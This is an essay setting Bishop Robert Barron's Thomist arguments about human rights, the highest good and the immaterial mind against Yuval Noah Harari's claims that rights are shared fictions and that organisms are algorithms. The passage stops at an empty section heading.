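# Bishop Robert Barron's critique of Yuval Noah Harari, transhumanism and dataism

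## What Harari argued in Sapiens and Homo Deus

Robert Barron, a Catholic bishop, and Yuval Noah Harari, an Israeli historian, hold opposed views of what a human being is. Harari describes humans as animals that came to rule the earth because they can believe in stories, and that may soon use technology to turn themselves into something else. Barron holds that humans bear the image of God and get their dignity from this. Their disagreement includes transhumanism, the project of using technology to overcome human limits such as ageing and death, and dataism, Harari's name for the creed that the universe is a flow of data and that a thing's worth depends on what it adds to data processing.

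Barron leads the diocese of Winona-Rochester in Minnesota and founded Word on Fire, a media ministry. He also argues for Catholicism to non-Catholic audiences. In 2022, for instance, he recorded *Christianity and the Catholic Church*, an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, a long-form interview show with a large following in science and technology.

Harari, born in Haifa in 1976, earned his doctorate at Oxford with a thesis on Renaissance military memoirs and teaches history at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. More than 80,000 students joined the first run of his online course on human history in 2013, according to the notice for his 2016 lecture *The Rise of Data Religion*. *Sapiens*, a history of the human species, came out in Hebrew in 2011 and in English in 2014. *Homo Deus*, about the future of the species, followed in English in 2016. He has since written *21 Lessons for the 21st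 Century* (2018) and *Nexus* (2024).

### Shared fictions

*Sapiens* starts with the question of how an unimportant African ape came to run the planet. Harari looks for the answer in how humans cooperate, not in the individual. In his 2015 TED talk *Why Humans Run the World*, Harari said that if he were left on a lonely island with a chimpanzee, he would bet on the chimpanzee to survive. But a thousand humans would easily beat a thousand chimpanzees, he argued, because that many chimpanzees cannot cooperate at all. Chimpanzees and wolves cooperate flexibly only with animals they know personally, while humans can do so with strangers.

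Harari argues that strangers can cooperate through shared fictions, which are things such as money, nations and rights that exist only because many people believe in them. People who believe the same story follow the same rules, so they can deal with each other without having met. The dollar bill is probably his clearest example. Nobody can eat or wear it, but a stranger in a supermarket will accept it in exchange for bananas.

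Harari's provocative word "fiction" rests on a more careful division of reality into three kinds, which naml.us' *A constructive critique of Sapiens and Homo Deus* identifies as the core theme of both books. According to Holding Pattern's summary of *Sapiens*, Harari calls them objective, subjective and inter-subjective. A mountain is objective because it exists whatever anyone believes. A headache is subjective because it ends when the sufferer stops feeling it. Money is inter-subjective because the dollar would keep its value if one person lost faith in it, but would become worthless if nearly everyone did.

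Harari distinguishes shared fictions from lies and private fantasies. In a passage of *Sapiens* reproduced in Quotosaurus, a collection of quotations, he writes that nobody was lying when the United Nations demanded in 2011 that Libya respect its citizens' human rights, even though the UN, Libya and human rights are all "figments of our fertile ...".

Harari therefore counts human rights, like money and nations, as stories. In the TED talk he said that if you cut a human being open, you will find a heart, kidneys, neurons and DNA, but no rights. He added that rights may be very good stories, but they are still stories, "just like God and heaven". In *Sapiens* he writes more bluntly that the liberal belief in the unique worth and rights of humans has "embarrassingly little in common with the scientific study of Homo sapiens".

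Harari states all of this as his own view, without qualification. But his dissection argument shows only that rights are not organs, which no defender of rights has ever claimed. To conclude that rights are "only a story", he also needs a premise, roughly that anything real apart from human belief is the sort of thing the natural sciences could find. He assumes this premise in his examples of objective reality, such as a mountain one can see, touch and smell. Anyone who thinks rights are grounded in God, as Barron does, will reject it.

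Harari still thinks some things matter. In *Homo Deus* he proposes suffering as the test of whether an entity is real. By this test a wounded soldier is real and a nation is not, because a nation cannot suffer, however badly it loses a war. He argues that fictions are tools and that people should not sacrifice their lives to them.

### Immortality, happiness, godlike powers

In *Homo Deus*, Harari thinks famine, plague and war have become manageable problems. *How humans might divide into a superclass and a useless class* (Smith, 2016) describes a London talk in which he explained that for most of history people fought all three and prayed to their gods for help. Sivers's notes on the book include Harari's claim that more people now die from eating too much than from eating too little. Harari expects a successful species to look for new projects, and in a passage Eliason quotes, he names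 them: overcoming old age and even death, making people positively happy, and upgrading humans into gods.

Harari treats death as a technical problem, but a hard one. He concedes that modern medicine has saved people from dying early but has not added a single year to the natural life span.

Harari explains happiness in biochemical terms. He writes that people never react to events in the outside world, only to sensations in their own bodies, so a promotion pleases because of the sensations that come with it. If so, the direct way to happiness is to change body chemistry. Sivers also lists, without attribution, the line that happiness is nothing but pleasure and freedom from pain. In the book, Harari presents this as the doctrine of John Stuart Mill, the nineteenth-century utilitarian, not as his own. He compares it with the Buddhist advice to stop chasing pleasant sensations altogether,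 which he describes with evident sympathy.

Harari means "gods" fairly literally. The ability to create life has always counted as divine, and he expects humans to acquire it. In *Homo Deus* (Harari and Myers, 2017), the transcript of a Carnegie Council event in New York, he says that all life was organic and evolved by natural selection for four billion years. Human design may now replace natural selection, and engineers may build the first inorganic living things. He also says medicine will move from healing the sick to upgrading the healthy.

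This is the transhumanist programme, which the book predicts humanity will attempt but does not advocate. At the Carnegie Council, Harari went straight on to the dangers. He warned that people understand their own minds about as badly as they once understood forests and rivers, and could wreck their minds in the same way. The rich could also buy biological superiority, which no king ever really had, and split humankind into castes.

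### A baboon, some bananas and a lion

The argument of *Homo Deus* depends mainly on the claim that organisms are algorithms. Harari defines an algorithm as a methodical set of steps for making calculations, solving problems and reaching decisions, which would include a recipe. His main illustration is a baboon, and he gave the fullest version of it in a February 2017 talk, also titled *Homo Deus*, in Santa Barbara, California.

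The baboon sees a tree with bananas on it and a lion nearby. If it stays away it may starve, and if it goes the lion may eat it. A good decision depends on how many bananas there are and how ripe they are, how far away the lion is and whether it looks hungry, and how fast the baboon can run.

Harari gives no figures, so the ones here are invented. If the baboon leaves the bananas alone, it has a 10 per cent chance of starving. If it goes for them, it has a chance *L* of being killed by the lion and, if it escapes and eats, a chance *S* of starving anyway. Its total risk of death in going for the bananas is therefore *L* + (1 − *L*) × *S*.

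| Situation (all numbers invented) | *L* | *S* | Risk if it goes | Risk if it stays | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lion asleep, ten ripe bananas | 4% | 2% | 5.9% | 10% | Courage: it runs for the tree |
| Lion asleep, two green bananas | 4% | 8% | 11.7% | 10% | Fear: it keeps away |
| Lion awake and hungry, ten ripe bananas | 25% | 2% | 26.5% | 10% | Fear: it keeps away |

Harari says the baboon calculates with its whole body rather than by doing arithmetic. Its senses collect the data, and its nervous system weighs the data in a split second and produces an emotion as the answer. Baboons whose emotions misjudged the odds left fewer descendants. Human feelings have the same origin, so on this view the urge to approach a lover or back away from a cliff edge is also the output of a calculation that natural selection shaped.

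This is a persuasive account of what fear is for, but it doesn't settle whether fear is nothing more than the calculation. A pocket calculator running the formula above would produce all three results, presumably without feeling anything.

Harari does make the stronger claim, but it is often hard to tell whether he is speaking for himself. In Santa Barbara he called it the "dominant view" and the "standard theory" in the life sciences. In the book, as Sivers records, he calls it "current scientific dogma", which is an odd way to describe something one simply believes. He also begins the talk's passage on free will by attributing the view to scientists. He reports that "scientists are saying" nature contains only deterministic and random processes, and that neither is freedom. A few sentences later, he calls free will a myth, no truer than heaven and hell, and no longer mentions scientists.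 It seems fair to treat that claim as his own. He uses the algorithm claim as a premise but keeps some distance from it.

What he builds on it is a short argument about machines, which appears in Harari (2017), in *The rise of the useless class*, an extract from the book:

1. Organisms, humans included, are assemblages of organic algorithms.
2. The material of a calculator makes no difference to the calculation. Two beads and two beads are four beads on an abacus of wood, iron or plastic.
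3. So there are no grounds for expecting anything an organic algorithm does to stay beyond the non-organic kind for ever.

The abacus step in Harari's argument is hard to dispute when applied to calculation, but his conclusion depends on whether calculation is all that organisms do.

### Intelligence without consciousness

Harari next claims that intelligence is separating from consciousness. Until recently, anything highly intelligent could also feel, as a doctor diagnosing an illness can. He argues that engineers are now building systems that solve problems better than people do but experience nothing. History News Network's review, *Yuval Noah Harari's new book, "Homo Deus," claims data will destroy human freedom*, treats this separation as central to the book.

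Harari estimates that 99 per cent of human qualities are redundant for most modern jobs, so a machine that outperforms people at the rest may be enough for employers. A robot that could replace a hunter-gatherer would be immensely difficult to design, because it would have to chip spear points, find edible mushrooms, track a mammoth and bandage wounds. A taxi driver or a cardiologist does a much narrower range of tasks. Automation could therefore create a "useless class" of people who are not merely unemployed but unemployable. Harari argues that governments built schools and hospitals for the masses partly because they needed soldiers and workers, and that they might lose interest once they needed neither.

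Harari consistently describes machines as non-conscious, which is in tension with his baboon example. If a feeling is a biochemical calculation, and the material of the calculator makes no difference, then a machine that ran the same calculation should have the feeling. He could reply that machines reach the same answers by different steps. That may be right, but then consciousness involves more than getting the right answer, and the baboon example hasn't explained it. Harari more or less admits this in *Homo Deus*, where he says that nobody knows how brain activity produces experience.

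### From humanism to dataism

The last part of the book is about whom people treat as an authority when they make decisions. Harari says medieval Europeans looked to God, and so to the Bible and the priest. Over the past two or three centuries, he argues, humanists moved authority to human feelings. In their view, the voter knows best, the customer is always right, and beauty is in the eye of the beholder. Humanists also base ethics on feelings, so if two men love each other and harm nobody, they see nothing to object to.

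Harari argues that this was good advice as long as feelings were the best available way to make decisions. They had survived millions of years of natural selection, and no church or secret police could read them from outside. A company with enough biometric data and computing power might be able to read them. Torenberg's *Dataism (and a new podcast, first episode w/ Marc Andreessen)* quotes a passage in which Harari concludes from his reading of the science that if a human is a bundle of algorithms without a single self, and those algorithms do not choose freely, then an external algorithm could in theory know people better than they can know themselves.

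Harari's example is a marriage proposal. Someone asks Google whether to accept, and Google, drawing on a lifetime of the person's emails and heart rates, recommends yes, with a probability of 87 per cent. It attributes the person's reluctance to an instinct from the African savanna, which gives good looks a weight of 30 per cent when their real effect on a long relationship is 11 per cent. Harari invented these numbers, as he did those in the baboon example. People often marry badly, so Google would only have to be better than the average human, not perfect, for people to defer to it.

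Dataism turns that habit of deferring into a creed. Harari set out his version of the idea in a newspaper essay of August 2016. Briggs's *The New Religion Of Dataism (Another Version Of Man-As-God)* quotes his definition, which attributes the view to "proponents of the Dataist worldview", a detail critics tend to drop. These proponents see the universe as a flow of data and organisms as little more than biochemical algorithms, and they believe humanity's cosmic vocation is to build an all-encompassing data-processing system and then merge into it. The notice for the Cambridge lecture likewise presents these ideas as beliefs of the "Data Religion".

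Harari deliberately calls dataism a religion. In *Salvation by algorithm*, Harari (2016) defines a religion as anything that legitimises human norms by arguing that they reflect some superhuman order, which includes both communism and dataism. He adds drily that religions spread more by making promises than by keeping them.

In *Homo Deus*, Harari describes a milder rival to dataism called techno-humanism, which is close to what others call transhumanism. Its followers want to upgrade humans while keeping them at the centre of things. Harari doubts that this position is stable, because techno-humanists treat the human will as the highest authority while developing the means to redesign it. Once people can change what they want, they can no longer rely on their wants to decide what to choose.

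### Possibilities rather than prophecies

Harari often qualified his claims. *A Glimpse into a Possible Future* (Diana, 2017) quotes his statement that the scenarios in the book are "possibilities rather than prophecies", and he repeatedly told audiences that anyone who disliked them could still do something about it. He noted that the same trains and electricity had served communist, fascist and democratic states. In an interview with Noema, he said there was a good chance that the supreme authority of algorithms would turn out to be "just a myth", though one that people would live by, and that he was not calling dataism good. When the interviewer suggested that success on these terms would destroy human autonomy and dignity, he answered that this was an open question.

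Harari isn't always so guarded. He opens the Santa Barbara talk by guessing that humans like us will be gone in a century or two at most. His disclaimers also apply only to the future, so a critic may take his claims about the present and the past, that rights are invented stories and that free will is a myth, as his settled opinions.

The algorithm claim is different because Harari hedges its premise. He told the Santa Barbara audience there is a chance that organisms "aren't algorithms after all", in which case "all this dream will turn out to be a fantasy". *Homo Deus* closes with three questions for the reader. A critical essay in Public Discourse (2018) quotes the first: "Are organisms really just algorithms, and is life really just data processing?" The other two are whether intelligence or consciousness is worth more, and what will happen to society when unconscious algorithms know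 us better than we know ourselves.

If organisms are not just algorithms, Harari's argument about machines loses its first premise and dataism loses its account of the human being. His account of human rights in *Sapiens* would still stand, because it doesn't depend on algorithms.

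## 2018 to 2022: Barron on human rights and the highest good

No known article, sermon, video or podcast by Barron names Harari. The titles in *Bishop Barron's Articles* from November 2022 to November 2025 cover subjects such as synods, abortion and moral theology, but not Harari. Word on Fire's descriptions of his podcast for the first half of 2018 mention the psychologist Jordan Peterson and the Avengers, but not Harari. Barron may have mentioned Harari in one of his many long interviews. But his known arguments are general, and anyone who applies them to Harari is going beyond what Barron is known to have said. Other Word on Fire writers have criticised Harari by name, so it is easy to mistake their arguments for Barron's.

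### The talk at Google

Early in 2018 Barron, then an auxiliary bishop in Los Angeles, spoke to employees at Google's headquarters in California. In the talk, *Religion and the opening up of the mind*, he compared the human mind to the search engine. People look something up, find it, and immediately want to look up something else. Barron connected this with the *intellectus agens*, or active intellect, of Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian he calls his great intellectual hero. He also borrowed the Jesuit philosopher Bernard Lonergan's line that the mind wants to know "everything about everything". Barron said the mind is empty like a stomach rather than a box, because it already knows what it wants instead of waiting for whatever someone puts in it.

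He thinks the will is just as restless, and illustrated this by asking why anyone gets out of bed. A man gets up to go to work, works to earn money, earns money to support his family, and supports his family because their flourishing makes him happy. He has no further reason for wanting to be happy. He wants to be happy "all the time and in an unconditioned way". Aquinas called this happiness *beatitudo*, and Barron said the best minds before modern science thought no question was more important than what it consists of.

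Aquinas looked for the highest good by elimination, and Barron followed him through four candidates. Wealth buys food, clothing and shelter, but someone who has these can go on to want friendship or philosophy, so wealth can't be what people ultimately want. People use honour to mark something already good, such as virtue, and the most honoured people are seldom the best. Power is a means, so people really want whatever it gets them. Barron called hedonism a noble classical position, but he argued that pleasure is a side effect. A sick person who recovers feels good, but the health matters more than the feeling.

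He concluded that the highest good cannot be "wealth, pleasure, power, honor, or anything else" in this world, and that only God can satisfy a desire without limits. He compared people who worship wealth to the 450 priests of Baal in the Bible, who hop around an altar and cut themselves while no fire comes down. Such people make a first million by thirty, he said, but the excitement fades and they need ten million by forty. By "worship" he meant treating something as having the highest worth, as the word's Old English form suggests, so he could say that atheists worship too. Harari would probably agree on that point, since he calls both communism and dataism religions.

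### Data as a highest good

Barron didn't add data to Aquinas's list of candidates for the highest good. He was friendly to his hosts and told them about using Google to look up a game in the 1937 World Series. He came closest to a warning when an employee asked how moral growth could keep pace with technology. He answered that technology has to serve love, "or else our technology will destroy us", because whatever people fail to manage spiritually ends up controlling them.

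The words "or anything else" do commit him to rejecting data as the highest value, and his talk contains what he would need to argue for it:

1. People want a thing either for its own sake or for the sake of something further.
2. They mostly want data for something further. A hospital records heart rates in order to treat patients, and the patients want treatment in order to be well. Data is like wealth and power in this respect.
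3. Some people want knowledge for its own sake, but every answer raises new questions, so no finite stock of answers brings the search to an end. Barron said the mind wants more than "the conglomeration of all particular truths". It wants the source of reality itself.
4. Data therefore cannot be the unconditioned good, however much of it there is.

Step 3 is the most interesting for dataism, whose followers hope to build a system that processes everything. In Barron's view, a mind with access to the finished system would still not have found what it was looking for.

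The argument has a gap before Barron turns to data, though. Even if every chain of reasons ends in something wanted for itself, the chains need not all end in the same thing. One person's reasons might stop at her children's welfare and another's at music. Barron gets a single end by treating each of these as a way of being happy and then describing the happiness as infinite. An infinite longing also doesn't prove that anything exists to satisfy it. The stomach comparison suggests that something does, since hungry animals live in a world with food in it. But natural selection could explain the restlessness by itself, because an ape that stayed content after one meal would have left fewer descendants than one that got hungry again.

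A convinced dataist can also reject Barron's measure of the highest good, which is whether it would satisfy a human being. Dataists deny that human satisfaction is the measure, so arguing that the data flow won't make anyone happy doesn't refute their creed, though it may still put people off taking it up.

The argument that pleasure is a side effect does better against Harari's biochemical account of happiness, in which people react only to their own bodily sensations. If the argument is right, a drug that produces only the sensation leaves out what the person wanted. For example, a mother whose child is missing wants the child to be safe. She would refuse a pill that made her feel sure the child was safe while the child stayed missing. Harari could reply that people only ever want the sensation, but then it is hard to see why she would refuse.

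One employee asked about the Buddhist teaching that people can move past desire altogether. Barron agreed that this was a fundamental difference. He said Buddhists aim to blow out the candle of desire, while Christians want to awaken desire and direct it properly, though he allowed that a "false self" full of errant desires should die. Harari, who writes sympathetically about the Buddhist advice, takes the Buddhist side. The two men agree that chasing one satisfaction after another fails, but the argument about wealth, honour, power and pleasure does not establish which remedy is better. Barron's is better only if there is an infinite good to direct desire towards.

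### Equality and the word "created"

Barron discussed human rights on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2022, after Fridman asked whether America was founded as a Christian nation. He answered that the founders mixed Christianity with Enlightenment rationalism and deism, the belief in a creator known by reason rather than revelation. He then focused on the word "created" in the Declaration of Independence's statement that all men are created equal.

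Barron argued that nobody can observe human equality. People differ in beauty, strength, intelligence and moral attainment, and the classical philosophers found these differences much more interesting than equality. Plato sorted citizens into three classes. Aristotle wanted to restrict politics to a small group of educated men with property, and thought some people were suited to slavery. Barron said that if humans are equal despite their differences, it is because they are all equally children of God. He expects that without God, people will "slide rapidly into an embrace of inequality". In *Bishop Barron on God, Equality, and the Founding of America*, Barron (2020) had already warned that the foundation of liberal democracy gives way once people leave God out.

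He told Fridman that the twentieth century bears this out. Like Peterson, he reads Nietzsche's "God is dead" as a lament, not a boast. He said that when people stop believing in good and evil and only the will to power remains, the powerful use the powerless for their own purposes, and nobody should be surprised "that death camps follow".

Word on Fire's *Are Human Rights Just Fictional Stories?* (2024) describes the passage of *Sapiens* in which Harari rewrites the Declaration of Independence in biological terms. In his version, men "evolved differently" and have "mutable characteristics" instead of inalienable rights, and the pursuit of happiness becomes the pursuit of pleasure. Harari traces the belief in equality to the Christian idea that every human has a soul, and he finds nothing in biology to replace it. He and Barron therefore agree that equality is not an objective fact if there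 is no Creator. Harari concludes that equality is a story, while Barron is sure that equality is real and so continues to believe in a Creator.

Given that shared premise, much depends on whether God exists, and the argument about rights can't settle that for anyone willing to call rights a story. Barron also argues for God's existence on separate grounds, telling Fridman that things which might not have existed need a cause outside the world, and that the world's mathematical order points to a mind behind it.

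### Looking for rights inside a body

Barron has not replied to Harari's remark about cutting a body open and finding no rights, but it seems fairly clear he would say that a surgeon wouldn't find a right if it depends on a person's relationship to God. On the podcast he accused naturalists, who explain everything by natural causes, of mistaking what they can observe for all that exists. He gave mathematics as a counterexample, since an equation has no location, yet he said it would "obtain in any possible world".

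The 2024 Word on Fire essay answers Harari directly, but Barron did not write it. The essayist charges Harari with assuming materialism, the view that only material things exist. The essayist argues that this view is self-defeating because anyone who argues for it has to use propositions and logical necessity, which are not material. If materialism is true, these too are invented stories, and nobody can give a sound argument for it.

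The essayist asserts, without showing why, that materialists must treat logic as fiction. Many materialists think that logic describes patterns in how material things behave, or that it consists of rules for using language, and neither view makes it fiction. To support the claim, the essayist would have to show that all such accounts fail.

The essay's argument from arithmetic is better. It would still be true that 2 + 2 = 4 if all humans died, and this truth has no length or weight. Of Harari's three kinds of reality, it fits neither the subjective nor the inter-subjective. He could call it objective, and he relies on something like that himself in his abacus example. But then something can be objective even if no one could find it by dissection, so the absence of rights from the body doesn't prove that they aren't objective. The argument allows for objective rights but doesn't show that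 any exist, and an atheist who believes in numbers could use it too.

The essayist also replies to Harari's appeal to evolution. Biologists study material things that reproduce over time, so their work can neither confirm nor rule out an immaterial creator. Long before Darwin, Christian thinkers such as Augustine did not read the days of Genesis as 24-hour periods. These arguments answer one objection to the Declaration's Creator but give no reason to believe in him.

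### Whether rights need God

Barron's warning about the death camps could be correct even if God does not exist. In that case belief in God would be a false story that keeps people from killing each other, which is more or less what Harari means by a useful shared fiction. Barron can't be content with that. In the same interview he criticised Peterson's advice to live as though God exists, calling it Enlightenment moral philosophy and not yet Christianity.

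The history is also less tidy than he suggests. The Soviet Union fits his account, since its rulers promoted atheism and killed millions of people. Nazi Germany fits less well, because most Germans still belonged to a church. Christians kept slaves for centuries while believing that everyone was a child of God. Denmark is now very secular, and Danes have not slid into an embrace of inequality. Barron could say that such countries still draw on inherited Christian beliefs, as he said that the American founders expressed the "residue" of an older Christian outlook. But if the residue can last for generations, the slide is not rapid, and it is hard to say what would count against his prediction.

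Fridman suggested that people tend towards the good, whether it comes from "God or some other source of deep moral meaning". Barron did not challenge this and moved on to Aristotle and the supreme good.

Secular philosophers have offered several such sources. Immanuel Kant thought that beings who can reason about how to act must never serve merely as tools for others. Joseph Raz held that a person has a right when some interest of theirs is important enough to put other people under a duty. John Rawls asked what principles people would agree to if they did not know their place in society. Rawls also had an answer to Barron's point that humans are unequal in every measurable quality. Some points inside a circle lie nearer the centre than others, but all are equally inside it. Likewise, people may have more or less of the capacity for a sense of justice, but everyone who has enough of it counts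 equally. Rawls admitted that people who permanently lack the capacity are a difficulty for him. Barron avoids this difficulty because he regards a severely disabled child as being as much a child of God as anyone else. This is probably his position's main advantage over the secular ones, though it doesn't show that the position is true.

Barron returned to the question in September 2025, when Tim Kaine, a Democratic senator from Virginia, objected to a Senate witness who had said that rights come from the Creator and not from laws or governments. Alpha News' *Bishop Barron rebukes Sen. Kaine's 'outrageous' comments about rights coming from government* quotes Barron's reply that government "secures" rights and "doesn't invent them". Kaine (2025), in *Why America's rights depend on laws, not divine decrees or religious authority*, answered that he accepts the Declaration's words about the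 Creator, but that people cannot count on rights that no law protects. They hardly disagree on that point, since Barron also thinks governments exist to secure rights. Kaine's other objection is harder to answer. If all rights come from God, he argues, a dictator can ignore the law and say he is doing God's will, as kings once did.

Barron's best answer to this is in a homily he gave to lawyers and judges in Minnesota in 2025, after the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. Fox News' *Charlie Kirk's death shows collapse of dialogue rooted in loss of faith* reports that he said law expresses the divine *Logos*, or reason, and is neither "a function of the will" nor a tool of the powerful. So a ruler who says only that God wills something has given no good grounds for it. Barron added that anyone can appeal to objective moral values "by virtue of being a rational creature". Atheists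 can therefore recognise rights too, and a follower of Kant might ask what God adds. Barron holds that without a divine mind there would be no rational moral order to appeal to. This claim about what makes rights real needs a different defence from his claim, in the same homily, that civil conversation breaks down without religion.

Barron took up the question again in *How to Have a Civil Debate in a Polarized World*, a Word on Fire podcast episode of 17 November 2025. Word on Fire's outline lists a segment of just over two minutes called "Do we really need God for human rights?", right after one on God and the priority of *logos* over will. This order suggests he gave much the same answer as in the homily.

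Harari can accept that rights are invented and still defend them, so he doesn't need Kant or Rawls. He calls rights very good stories, and TED sums up his attitude to shared fictions in general as "that's OK". People invented speed limits too, and drivers who ignore them still get fined. Barron would probably reply that whoever creates a right can also abolish it. The Christian Post quotes him on rights that became "eminently alienable" whenever this served the government's purposes. But Harari's fictions last as long as most people believe in them, whatever a minister decides. A whole society can still believe the wrong thing, though. In a country where nearly everyone accepts slavery, Barron can say that the slaves have a right to freedom and that their owners are violating it. Harari can't, because too few people there believe the story that would give them that right. He can still object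 to their suffering, which he counts as real. That objection covers most of what is wrong with slavery, but not the case of a slave whose owner treats him kindly and who has never thought of wanting anything else.

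## 2023: Barron on the mind and the claim that organisms are algorithms

Barron's arguments about rights do not address Harari's other main claim, that organisms are algorithms. Any answer Barron has to it must come from what he says about the mind, and much of that dates from 2023. On 14 January he gave the keynote at the first Wonder Conference, a Word on Fire event in Dallas on science and religion. OSV News' *First-ever Wonder Conference boldly goes to frontier of ‘science and religion’* reported an attendance of about 1,000.

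He called the address "Three Paths Beyond Scientism". Word on Fire defines scientism as the view that people can make authentic truth claims only about matters "treatable through the scientific method". Barron answers that the world is intelligible, that the mind is immaterial, and that nobody can avoid metaphysics, the study of what exists beyond the physical world. Neither Word on Fire's summary nor the OSV News report mentions Harari.

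The argument from intelligibility starts from scientists' assumption that the world has an order an enquiring mind can work out. Barron developed it in March at the University of Notre Dame, where, according to The Observer's *‘The closer God is, the more alive we are’* (2023), he said that only "a creative and personal intelligence" can finally explain this order. Some of the order hardly needs explaining, since nobody could have evolved in a chaotic world to ask about it. But apes on the savanna had no use for quantum mechanics, and their descendants worked it out anyway, so Barron does raise a real question. It is harder to show that a mind is the only possible answer. The argument also doesn't count against Harari's claim that organisms are algorithms, because an algorithm inside a baboon would itself be part of the intelligible order.

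The argument about metaphysics is that scientism fails its own test. No experiment could show that only experiments give knowledge, so people who believe this do so on philosophical grounds. Barron (2017) had already called scientism self-refuting in his *Keynote Address* to a convocation of Catholic leaders. The self-refutation argument counts against the premise behind Harari's dissection argument, that whatever is real is the sort of thing the natural sciences could find. It doesn't count against the claim that organisms are algorithms, because someone could propose that as an ordinary scientific hypothesis and still think that ethics and poetry give knowledge.

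That leaves the mind.

### The triangle

Barron follows Aristotle and Aquinas in calling the mind immaterial, meaning that understanding is not wholly the act of a bodily organ. The accounts of the Dallas address include this conclusion but not the argument for it. Barron came close to one step of that argument at Notre Dame, where he described pure numbers as "invisible things" that lie outside ordinary experience.

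The steps themselves are much older. Aristotle held that the senses perceive individual things, while knowledge is of universals, meaning what many individual things have in common. Aquinas built an argument about the intellect on this contrast, with a stone as his example. Catholic philosophers now often use a triangle, as Edward Feser did in a conversation with the neurosurgeon Michael Egnor that Mind Matters' *A simple triangle can disprove materialism* (2019) presents. The argument runs roughly like this:

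1. Any triangle that someone draws has sides of particular lengths. It is equilateral, isosceles or scalene, and it can't be all three. The same goes for a triangle pictured in the imagination.
2. The concept of a triangle has no particular side lengths and covers every triangle equally.
3. Someone who understands what a triangle is has this general concept in mind, and not merely a picture.
4. Whatever a bodily organ takes in, it takes in as something particular, with a size and a place, as the eye takes in this red patch here.
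5. So understanding what a triangle is cannot be wholly the act of a bodily organ.

René Descartes had a good example for the third step. Nobody can picture a thousand-sided figure clearly enough to tell it from one with 999 sides, but anyone who can count understands the difference, so having a concept is not the same as having an image.

The contrast between particular and general comes from Aristotle, and the fourth step from Aquinas, who thought that a thing receives according to its own nature, and that a material organ could therefore receive a form only as the form of some individual. Barron's known contribution is to endorse the conclusion and use it against scientism.

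An obvious objection is that strokes and alcohol impair people's ability to do geometry. Aquinas knew that injury could stop people thinking. He explained that the intellect works on images supplied by bodily organs, so damage to the organs deprives it of material. In *Re-naturalizing the Body*, Barron (2025) describes the soul as intimately tied to the body and present in every part of it, rather than as a separate thing controlling it from outside. This view is consistent with what neurologists see, but it would be consistent with almost anything they might see. Brain scans therefore can't do much to support or refute it, and the case for it depends entirely on the five steps.

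### The sheep and the baboon

Even if all five steps hold, much of Harari's account survives. Aquinas treated sensation, memory, imagination and emotion as acts of bodily organs, in humans as well as in animals. He used an example similar to the baboon, a sheep that runs from a wolf although there is nothing painful about the wolf's colour or shape. The sheep judges the wolf to be dangerous, and Aquinas attributed this judgement to an "estimative power" with a bodily organ. He thought humans had a counterpart of this power, which the physicians of his day located in the middle of the head. He would have asked who gave the baboon its instincts, but he had no reason to insist that its fear was more than bodily.

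Harari's premise is that organisms, including humans, are entirely algorithms, so strictly speaking one exception is enough to refute it. His predictions require a much weaker claim. A machine can drive a taxi without grasping what a triangle is. Harari imagines Google advising someone on a marriage proposal based on heart rates and attraction, which Aquinas would have assigned to the body. If a company can read people's feelings from outside, it can both advise and steer them, whether or not their intellects are material.

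Barron also worries about that steering. His May 2023 article for Word on Fire, *“Mrs. Davis” and Getting Off the Grid*, discusses *Mrs. Davis*, a television series in which a nun, Sister Simone, sets out to destroy an artificial intelligence that almost everyone on earth gladly obeys. When her colleagues speak of the algorithm as a benevolent mother, she answers, "Not she, it." Barron observes that the algorithm has most of the qualities people associate with God, including something like providence, and he calls it an idol. Its programmer had been pitching an advertising system to Buffalo Wild Wings, a chain of chicken restaurants, and Barron enjoys this as an example of hubris.

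This is the closest Barron comes to dataism in 2023. The series depicts a world close to the one Harari describes, but Barron's complaint is about worship and freedom. He never says that the algorithm fails to understand anything, and he describes it as knowing "all that can be known", or nearly. He and his co-host Brandon Vogt also devoted a podcast episode to the series, and Word on Fire lists artificial intelligence, God and free will among its themes.

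Barron then says that real social media algorithms get people to think and desire what serves other people's interests: "we're not using them; they're using us." He appeals to "study after study" without naming one. The evidence is mixed. Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, switched thousands of Facebook and Instagram users to feeds in date order for three months around the 2020 US election. The users spent much less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes hardly changed. So the algorithms probably held people's attention, but there was little sign that they shaped people's opinions.

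If Barron is right that people are being steered, this supports Harari's view that outsiders can manipulate human desires. But the two disagree about what to do next. Barron tells readers to check their screen time, compare it with the time they spend praying, and consider getting off the grid. That advice assumes they are free to take it, but Harari calls free will a myth.

### The geometry book

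The weakest point of the triangle argument is the claim that a material thing can only represent something particular. The ink in a geometry book has a definite size and position, yet the printed definition of a triangle covers every triangle. A particular material thing can evidently represent something general, so a thought doesn't need an immaterial mind merely because it is general.

Followers of Aquinas usually reply that the book gets its meaning from the people who use it. Ink means something only because writers and readers agree to use it that way, and if nobody had ever been able to read, the marks would just be stains. The reader's own thought can't also get its meaning from something else, or meaning would have no original source.

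This seems right about books, but it replaces the original premise, that matter cannot carry general content, with the premise that matter cannot carry general content without borrowing it. A materialist will say that brains do carry it without borrowing. On one common proposal, a brain state is about triangles because triangles of all kinds set it off and because it guides what the person does with them. George Berkeley, who was not a materialist, pointed out in the eighteenth century that a geometer can prove something about all triangles from a single drawn one by making no use of its particular lengths, so on this view a thing's generality lies in how someone uses it.

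The American philosopher James Ross tried to close this gap with a puzzle from Saul Kripke. Kripke invented an operation called "quus":

- *x* quus *y* = *x* + *y*, if both numbers are below 57
- *x* quus *y* = 5, otherwise

If a calculator has only ever handled numbers below 57, all its past answers fit both addition and quus. An engineer could open it and predict that it will show 125 for 68 + 57. But machines malfunction, and only the designer's intention, not anything in the calculator's physics, makes 125 the correct output and 5 the fault. Ross concluded that no physical process is, in itself, definitely addition, and that since people do definitely add, their thinking is not purely physical.

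Feser defends Ross's argument in *Kripke, Ross, and the Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, stressing that it doesn't depend on conscious sensation, the usual starting point for modern critics of materialism. Peter Dillard had rejected the argument in *Two Unsuccessful Arguments for Immaterialism* (2011). Kripke's puzzle poses a difficulty for the argument because it applies to people. Nothing in a person's past, including what went through their head, seems to settle that they meant plus and not quus. Feser argues that Ross's position doesn't really conflict with Kripke's. Ross himself said that people who doubt whether anyone ever definitely adds, or reasons validly, undermine their own case, because they need valid reasoning to make it.

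That answer is serious, though perhaps not decisive. For reasoning, it may be enough that people agree on 125 and correct anyone who says 5. If so, human addition is only as definite as human practice makes it, and it requires nothing immaterial.

### Metaphor or finding

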